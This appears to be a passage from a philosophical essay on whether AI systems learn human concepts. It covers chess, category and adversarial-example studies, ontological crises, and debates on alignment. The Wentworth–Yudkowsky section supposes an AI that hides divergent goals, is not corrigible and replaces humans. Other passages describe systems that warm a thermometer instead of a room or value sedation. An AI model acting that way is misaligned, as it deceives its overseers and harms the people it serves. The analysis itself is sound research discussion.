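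Shani and colleagues first had an algorithm sort each model's points into as many groups as there were human categories. They then scored how well the groups matched the categories, on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which equaled or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size.

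Two much simpler programs, Word2Vec and GloVe, came close to the best scores of modern language models. They represent each word as a single point, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. People write "chair" and "table" in similar contexts because they already think of both as furniture, so a program can copy the category from their sentences without any other information about chairs. Agreement between language models and people about such categories is therefore weak evidence that a mind with no exposure to human writing would form them too.

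The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item was to the name of its category, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. This method may miss typicality that a model represents in some way other than distance. Du and colleagues studied models' choices and found that these resembled people's more closely. As with Dennett's frames, a system's behavior can show a pattern that has no obvious match inside the system.

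Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently people and models compress the items. Their measure adds two quantities, and a lower total is better:

- *Complexity* is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. If we sort sixteen animals into four groups of four, knowing an animal's group reduces the possibilities from sixteen to four, which is 2 bits. A single group would give 0 bits and sixteen groups would give 4.
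- *Distortion* is the average squared distance between an item's point and the centre of its group.

The groups that the algorithm found in the models had lower totals than the human categories, however many groups it made. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep apparently inefficient categories that help them reason flexibly. If they are right, a mind that aimed only at short descriptions would form different concepts from ours, which would count against the view that compression alone can produce folk concepts.

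However, their comparison seems to favour the models, because it measures distortion by distances in a model's own space, and the algorithm chooses groups that keep these distances small. People formed their categories without seeing that space, so it would be surprising if those categories scored as well. A fairer test would also measure the models' groups by distances derived from human judgements. The finding that models capture broad categories better than typicality does not depend on this comparison, and it resembles what Koepke and colleagues found for pictures and captions.

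### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games, so it cannot have copied human chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports a search for these concepts by probing, the method Li and colleagues used to read the pieces on an Othello board from a network's internal activity. With this method, the researchers could accurately calculate the values of many human concepts from the trained AlphaZero network.

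The AlphaZero result is much better evidence for independent discovery than anything from language models. But AlphaZero and human players have the same board, rules and goal, so the result doesn't show that minds with different senses or goals would converge on the same concepts. A successful probe also shows only that the network contains the information, and the network may not use it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, addressed the second limit by changing the activity inside AlphaZero's network. They represented strategic themes from a collection of chess puzzles as directions in the space of that activity. When they pushed the activity slightly in a theme's direction, the network solved more puzzles on that theme, at least for the directions that captured their themes best. AlphaZero therefore seems to use some of the concepts that human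 players use.

Their main aim was to find concepts that people *don't* have. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected, and looked for a direction that distinguished them. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

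- *Could another network learn it?* They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- *Was it new to people?* They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

In one example, White has a rook and queen near Black's exposed king. Most strong players would continue the attack by capturing with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to the back row so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and reduces the immediate pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

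Schut and colleagues taught such concepts to four grandmasters, the highest rank of chess player. Each grandmaster first tried to solve some puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
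|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. All four improved, but one gained only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. One player called AlphaZero's ideas "something new", and another comment was that the moves were "not natural". Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write in the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, that the results "suggest" an improvement, where the earlier version had "show".

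AlphaZero's strange concepts count against the idea that every good predictor will end up with exactly the human concepts. They count less against the weaker view that minds can learn one another's concepts. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the first filter, and fewer than one candidate in forty did, so we can't conclude that people could learn the rest. The experiment also tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts, whereas the hope for alignment is that a machine will have ours.

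### Cats that only a network can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network give the wrong answer. For instance, a change too small for people to notice may make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such errors, which many researchers had thought of as bugs, often come from real patterns in the data that predict the right answer very well but make no sense to people.

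In one test, researchers labelled altered pictures according to what a network mistook them for, so a dog that the network took for a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, such a collection is full of mistakes. Yet a new network trained on it could classify unaltered pictures, so the alterations must have contained something that is also present in real pictures of cats.

By Dennett's criterion, these features are real patterns that people don't notice, like the bar code after he had rewritten it in groups of four. Later work has questioned how alien or how useful they are:

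- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things that people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether they are really useful. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.
- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples are, after all, quirks of one particular network and do not use any feature of the data.

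These objections make the features less mysterious, but they don't restore the match with the human concept. A network tracks the concept of a cat if something inside it changes as cats come and go. This network's internal variable tracks cats very well in ordinary photographs, but in the altered photograph it changes even though the animal is still a dog. The network learned from labels people chose, so reproducing human labels does not guarantee learning the human concept, and tests on ordinary examples may not reveal the difference.

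### What a test of cruelty would need

None of these experiments tested moral concepts directly. They dealt with photographs, household objects, animals and chess positions. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) probably comes closest. It compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, represent 4,442 words. Emotion was one of its five main areas, and both models closely matched people outside sensation and movement. But identifying "funeral" as a sad word is very different from identifying which acts are cruel. Both models were also trained on text in which people describe their feelings.

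A better test would follow the example of AlphaZero. Researchers could remove all speech and writing from recordings of people at work, train a network to predict what happens next in them, and then probe the network for a representation of cruelty. A network that learned to predict which apprentices would leave their jobs might well have an internal variable that was high when a foreman humiliated them.

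The researchers would have to check that they hadn't found something simpler than cruelty. If the variable was also high when a doctor put a needle into a patient's back, it would probably represent pain. They could test cases in which someone suffers for his own good, and cases in which nobody shows distress but a person who knew the background would call the act cruel. They could also alter the variable, as Schut and colleagues did with chess themes, and see whether the network's predictions about the apprentices changed.

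A positive result would be good evidence that a mind can find the concept of cruelty without learning the word. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because silent recordings leave out most of what people know about one another. If the researchers included speech, the network would hear people calling one another cruel and could copy the concept from them.

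## Keeping goals attached to human concepts as models and the world change

A company whose network had learned the concept of cruelty could use that concept to warn foremen who humiliate their apprentices, or to work out how much humiliation apprentices will put up with before they resign. Both uses would rely on the same internal variable, so we can infer little about a system's goals from finding that variable in it.

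Suppose two systems draw up staff rotas for a care home, and both predict equally well how content each resident will be under a given rota. One picks the rota that makes the residents most content. The other picks the cheapest, and considers contentment only because complaints from unhappy residents' families cost money. The two may produce almost the same rotas for years, but they differ when a resident has no family, because the second system can save money by neglecting her.

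Researchers could alter the variable for contentment and see whether the rotas changed, as researchers did with chess themes in AlphaZero. But both systems' rotas would change, so the test would show only that each system uses the concept, not whether it aims at contentment or just uses it to avoid complaints. To find that out, researchers would have to test cases where contentment and savings conflict. Even if the first system passed, its goal would still have to refer to contentment as its model of the residents improved.

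### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc (2011) named the problem of carrying a goal from one model to another in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is a system that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by its programmers in terms of the movement of atoms. If the system adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case its goal no longer determines what it should do.

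The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the system's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the room, not the signal. A system whose goal was defined only by the signal might warm the thermometer instead of the room.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal. The system starts with a utility function *U*, which gives a number to every state in its old model. He looks for a map φ that, for each state of the new model, assigns probabilities to the old states it might correspond to. The value of a new state is the average value of those old states, weighted by their probabilities.

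To find the map, he uses simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the system acts, the state changes, and the system receives an observation. He also introduces a second map, φ<sup>−1</sup>, which goes from the old model to the new one and need not exactly reverse the first. A good pair of maps should let either model stand in for the other, which he checks as follows:

1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
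2. Use the old model to predict what a certain action will do.
3. Translate the result back with φ<sup>−1</sup>.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

If *T*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>1</sub> are the tables of what an action does in the old and new models, φ<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub>φ should be close to *T*<sub>1</sub>. If *A*<sub>0</sub> and *A*<sub>1</sub> are the tables of what the system will observe in each state, *A*<sub>0</sub>φ should be close to *A*<sub>1</sub>. De Blanc also makes both comparisons in the other direction. He measures each difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record events that follow one set of probabilities using a code designed for another. A program then searches for the maps that minimize the total.

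De Blanc tested this on a system that models its world as a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map that his program found, with probabilities rounded. The last column adds a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

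| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The system therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it would go to the second square but give the middle square half the full score.

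De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the new corridor, but by his figures its middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time, because the old model has nothing corresponding to it. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the system keeps the same sensors and the same possible actions.

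### Heating the wrong room

De Blanc's method compares only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states, so it can produce a translation that is mathematically perfect but wrong.

Suppose a care home has one heater, and a system can press a button to switch it between Ann's room and Ben's. Ann is frail, so the designers give a value of 1 to the state in which her room is warm and 0 to the other. The system's only sensor shows that the heater is running. The system later adopts a model that describes the heater by the position of a valve, X or Y, which the button switches. One map between the models matches X with Ann's room and Y with Ben's, and another does the reverse. Both reproduce every prediction exactly, so de Blanc's test gives each a perfect score, but with one of them the system will heat Ben's room instead of Ann's.

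A thermometer in Ann's room would rule out the wrong map, but better sensors won't help if the old model left out a distinction that mattered. For example, the old model might contain only calm residents and distressed ones, with the designers giving calm ones a value of 1. The new model distinguishes residents calmed by a nurse's visit from residents calmed by sedation, but the two look the same on camera. The map with the best score counts both states as calm, and it correctly predicts what the camera will show after every action. The system will then value sedation as highly as a visit. The designers would say that they never meant this, but the old model doesn't include the distinction they had in mind, so comparing the two models can't recover it.

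De Blanc remarks that humans also face ontological crises and suggests studying how they resolve them. Bakker (2017), in *From Scripture to Fantasy*, discusses a good example found by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. When patients look back on a painful procedure, their pain ratings follow the average of the worst moment and the last one, regardless of how long the procedure lasted.

Suppose one procedure lasts ten minutes, with pain that averages 6 out of 10, peaks at 8 and ends at 7. A second is the same for ten minutes but continues for ten more, in which the pain averages 3 and ends at 1. The second involves more pain in total, 90 units against 60. But patients will remember it as milder, with a score of 4.5 against 7.5 if we average the peak and the final pain. The everyday concept of how much something hurts now covers two different quantities, total pain and remembered pain, and a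 doctor who wants to reduce pain has to decide which one matters to her. Kahneman chooses remembered pain, on the grounds that memories are all that people keep. Many patients would disagree while they were going through the extra ten minutes. A perfect model of both quantities would not show which one the doctor should reduce, for the same reason that predicting value judgements does not show which are correct.

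### What Wentworth and Yudkowsky expect

De Blanc's two corridors are so alike that translation is easy. If an AI's model of the world were very different from ours, a faithful translation of "person" might be extremely long, or might not exist in any form the system could use. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky to this possibility. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone, had written that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

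By a "delta", Wentworth means a small difference between two people's beliefs that explains most of their other disagreements. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. When Wentworth supposes that it is false, he becomes about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, and a 99% chance of disaster seems reasonable to him. He describes an extreme case in which people build AI systems far more powerful than themselves and cannot translate human concepts into the systems' terms at all:

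- Engineers can't give the AI human values or get it to do what they mean, because it can't represent what their words mean.
- They can't make it corrigible, or willing to let people correct it, unless corrigibility is such a natural concept that even a very alien mind has it.
- If the AI wants to keep humans around, it will apply its own concept of a human, and may replace us with something cheaper that fits the concept equally well.
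- Researchers who look inside the AI will find only rough correlations with human concepts, which will fail in new situations.
- The AI will know that its goals differ from ours and will have a reason to hide them.

Wentworth admits this is oversimplified. He thinks the more realistic danger is that a translation exists but is very long, so engineers would need great precision to build it into a system. If most human concepts have fairly short translations, all these methods become possible again. He thinks short translations are more likely, but gives Yudkowsky's view a weight of about 10–20%.

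In the comments, Yudkowsky gave a less sweeping view than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. He expects an AI to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world, and would not be surprised if it had thoughts about electrons. He expects more differences in concepts about actions, and the most in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what is easy depends on who is trying. An AI that never experienced effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method worked on them. Yudkowsky thinks that human values and corrigibility are both heavily reflective.

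Several commenters doubted that this would keep an AI from learning them. One thought he could learn what an alien species valued, or what it found easy to understand, without relying on introspection. Another expected any system that predicts people to represent their values, including those they are still working out. Knowing what someone is getting at helps to predict her fumbling attempts to say what she values, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict students' mistakes. A sceptic replied that the values people state and those their choices reveal are both too incoherent to guide an AI in circumstances very unlike today's.

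The commenters make a good case that an AI could represent human values. In the same way, teachers know which lessons their pupils will find easy, even when the teachers find them all equally easy. But Yudkowsky's point still matters when engineers try to use the concept. A system might have an accurate concept of what people find easy to understand and still judge plans by how easily it understands them itself. If engineers tell that system to propose only plans that are easy to understand, it may propose plans that no human can follow.

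Yudkowsky raised a separate worry, which he guessed accounted for more of the disagreement. Even if a short translation exists, he doubts that engineers can use machine learning to point an AI reliably at any goal they choose. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect training to do this either, so neither man thinks shared concepts would be enough. Wentworth hopes for other methods, such as "retargeting the search", which would mean finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a new target, stated in the system's own concepts.

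Wentworth and Lorell later proved their theorem about natural latents, but it concerns only what information a model must contain. Engineers would still have to find the right concept inside the system and make the system's goals refer to that concept. The concept would also have to remain accurate when the system searched hard for plans that satisfied it. Suppose a system's concept of human welfare agrees with ours except that it gives one plan in a million a far higher score than it deserves. A system that compares ten plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. One that compares ten million will almost certainly find several and rank them highest.

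### Shortcuts that depend on the past

Improving a model is not the only way to break the link between a goal and what it refers to, since the people it describes may change. R. Scott Bakker, a Canadian novelist and philosopher, thinks that such changes will undermine the whole of folk psychology. A short statement of his argument appears on the philosophy blog Synthetic Zero:

1. Our ancestors had no way of observing brains, so people evolved shortcuts for predicting one another from cues, such as a smile or a tone of voice.
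2. These shortcuts work only while the cues remain reliably connected to what is happening inside people.
3. Engineers will soon be able to alter brains, and this will change the connections.
4. People will then go on using the shortcuts in situations that seem to suit them but where they no longer work. Bakker calls such a situation a crash space.

His short story *Crash Space* (2015), published in a philosophy journal, explores what might happen if people could adjust their own emotions. Guilt, for instance, makes people behave better partly because they can't turn it off. If a woman who owes £50 could delete her guilt about the debt, her lender could no longer rely on that guilt to make her repay him.

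In an interview with Krašovec and Bauer, *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, Bakker says that knowledge alone can have a similar effect. Teachers used to call some students lazy. Now that they can often identify a cause in the student's brain, they no longer feel entitled to judge the student's character. Bakker expects moral judgement to become harder and eventually impossible as more causes are discovered, though he calls this a simplistic toy model.

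This example is weaker than the one about guilt. A teacher who calls a boy lazy expects him to read better if she threatens to keep him in after school. If he is dyslexic, that prediction will fail, and learning about his dyslexia will help her make better ones. The word "lazy" still describes his friend, who reads well when there is a prize. Moral judgement would break down only if people thought every causal explanation was an excuse, and they generally don't. A thief's greed has causes in his brain too, but few people would excuse him for that reason.

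Bakker's concern about machines that imitate human cues is more serious. In *Artificial Meaning*, an essay he wrote in about 2017 and posted in 2025, he describes how few cues people need to respond to a machine as if it were human. In one experiment, people in a brain scanner played an animated game of catch with what they took to be two other players. A program controlled both players and eventually stopped throwing the participants the ball. The participants felt hurt, and Bakker says social exclusion activates some of the same brain regions as physical pain. He also mentions a dating site whose 70,000 simple bots apparently persuaded millions of men that women were interested in them.

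Much of what people communicate without words has been hard to exploit because nobody could fully explain how it works. Bakker (2026), in *The ‘Sapir Line’ and the Ongoing AI Apocalypse*, warns that AI systems are about to decipher it from large amounts of data, and that companies will use it to sell things. In another post that month, he compares these unconscious reflexes to software flaws that are harmless until someone discovers them.

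Bakker, an eliminativist, holds that the word "belief" can be useful without referring to anything, as "God" can for someone who is not religious. But he explains the success of folk psychology by saying that its cues are reliably connected to hidden states of the brain. Dennett could accept this explanation, since a reliable connection of that kind would make belief talk capture a real pattern. Bakker's argument therefore suggests that the pattern may not last, but it does not show that beliefs were never real. Dennett's criterion allows for patterns that end, such as a glider in Conway's Game of Life, which is a real pattern until it runs into an eater.

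### Friends who never do favours

Dennett had a similar fear late in his life. His *Atlantic* essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023) compares making AI systems that pass for human beings to counterfeiting money, which societies have always punished severely because it destroys trust. In a passage that Crooked Timber quotes, he says that people naturally take the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and that this is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, so he feared that whoever controlled such systems could use them to control everyone else (extract in Wadler, 2023, *The Problem with Counterfeit People*). He wanted to outlaw the creation of counterfeit people (Daily Nous, *Dennett on AI*).

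Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* finds this surprising from a philosopher who had argued against the idea of zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious people but are not conscious. Dennett seemed to hold that if two things are indistinguishable, neither can be a fake. He could answer that counterfeit people are distinguishable if we observe them for long enough. A program can promise to repay £50, but months later nobody may remember the promise. The program fits the pattern of a friend for an afternoon but not for a year. This answer would not apply to a machine that kept its promises for decades, but by Dennett's standards that machine might not be counterfeit.

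We can calculate how such programs would affect a real pattern. Suppose a woman asks each of a hundred online acquaintances for ten favours. Half of them write in a friendly way. The friendly ones do 90% of the favours she asks for, and the others do 10%. Recording which favours she receives takes 1,000 bits if she ignores tone. If she knows everyone's tone, an ideal code needs only about 469 bits, so friendliness saves about 531.

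Now suppose that bots replace half of the acquaintances, chosen at random. The bots are always friendly and never do favours. Friendly acquaintances now grant only 30% of the favours she asks. Recording the outcomes takes about 811 bits without using tone and 778 with it, a saving of only 33 bits. In this situation, which Bakker would call a crash space, she will usually be disappointed if she goes on trusting everyone who is friendly.

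But friendliness still predicts favours from people as well as it ever did. If she can find out which acquaintances are bots, she needs 100 bits to record which they are, none for the bots' refusals, and about 235 for the favours she asks of people. The total is 335 bits, far fewer than 778. The old concept of a friendly acquaintance no longer describes her messages well, but a revised one that distinguishes people from bots does. A law requiring companies to label their bots would tell her which acquaintances are bots. Without it, the better pattern would still exist, but she might be unable to use it.

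### Who gets to revise the concept

In the discussion on Synthetic Zero, the blog's host argues that people can adapt to crash spaces, where their intuitions no longer fit the world, by changing their ideas, their surroundings and even, with technology, the intuitions themselves. Bakker replies that crash spaces are biological, so no new story about ourselves will repair them. He adds that every device we invent to support our failing intuitions will probably make them fail faster.

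Bakker is right that people can't revise a reflex just by learning that it misleads them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer after we have measured both, but we can rely on the measurement. Similarly, a man may be unable to stop feeling that a chatbot likes him, but he can refuse to lend it money. Shopkeepers learned to check banknotes without learning to see forgeries at a glance. The harder problem is that bots may change faster than people can adjust. If companies change how their bots behave every week, and people need a month to learn the signs, what they learn will already be out of date.

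People also revise concepts because they change their minds about what matters. One commenter on Wentworth's post gives marriage as an example. Not long ago, many people would have said that two men could not be married to each other, and that argument has quickly faded. Much of the pattern carried over, since men who are married to each other also share homes and debts and inherit from each other. If someone had built a system to protect married couples and fixed the older concept in its goals, it would now leave some of them out.

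It would therefore be a mistake to tie an AI's goals permanently to the concepts of the people who built it. But letting the goals follow whatever people currently mean is also risky, because the system may influence what they mean. Suppose the care home gives its residents chatbots, and after a year they say they no longer miss their families and would call this a good life. They may have discovered that they like quiet, or the chatbots may have worn down their wish for company. De Blanc's method could not distinguish these cases, because it compares only what the old and new models predict. The designers would have to examine how the change happened, for example by checking whether the residents still approved of it after a month without the chatbots.
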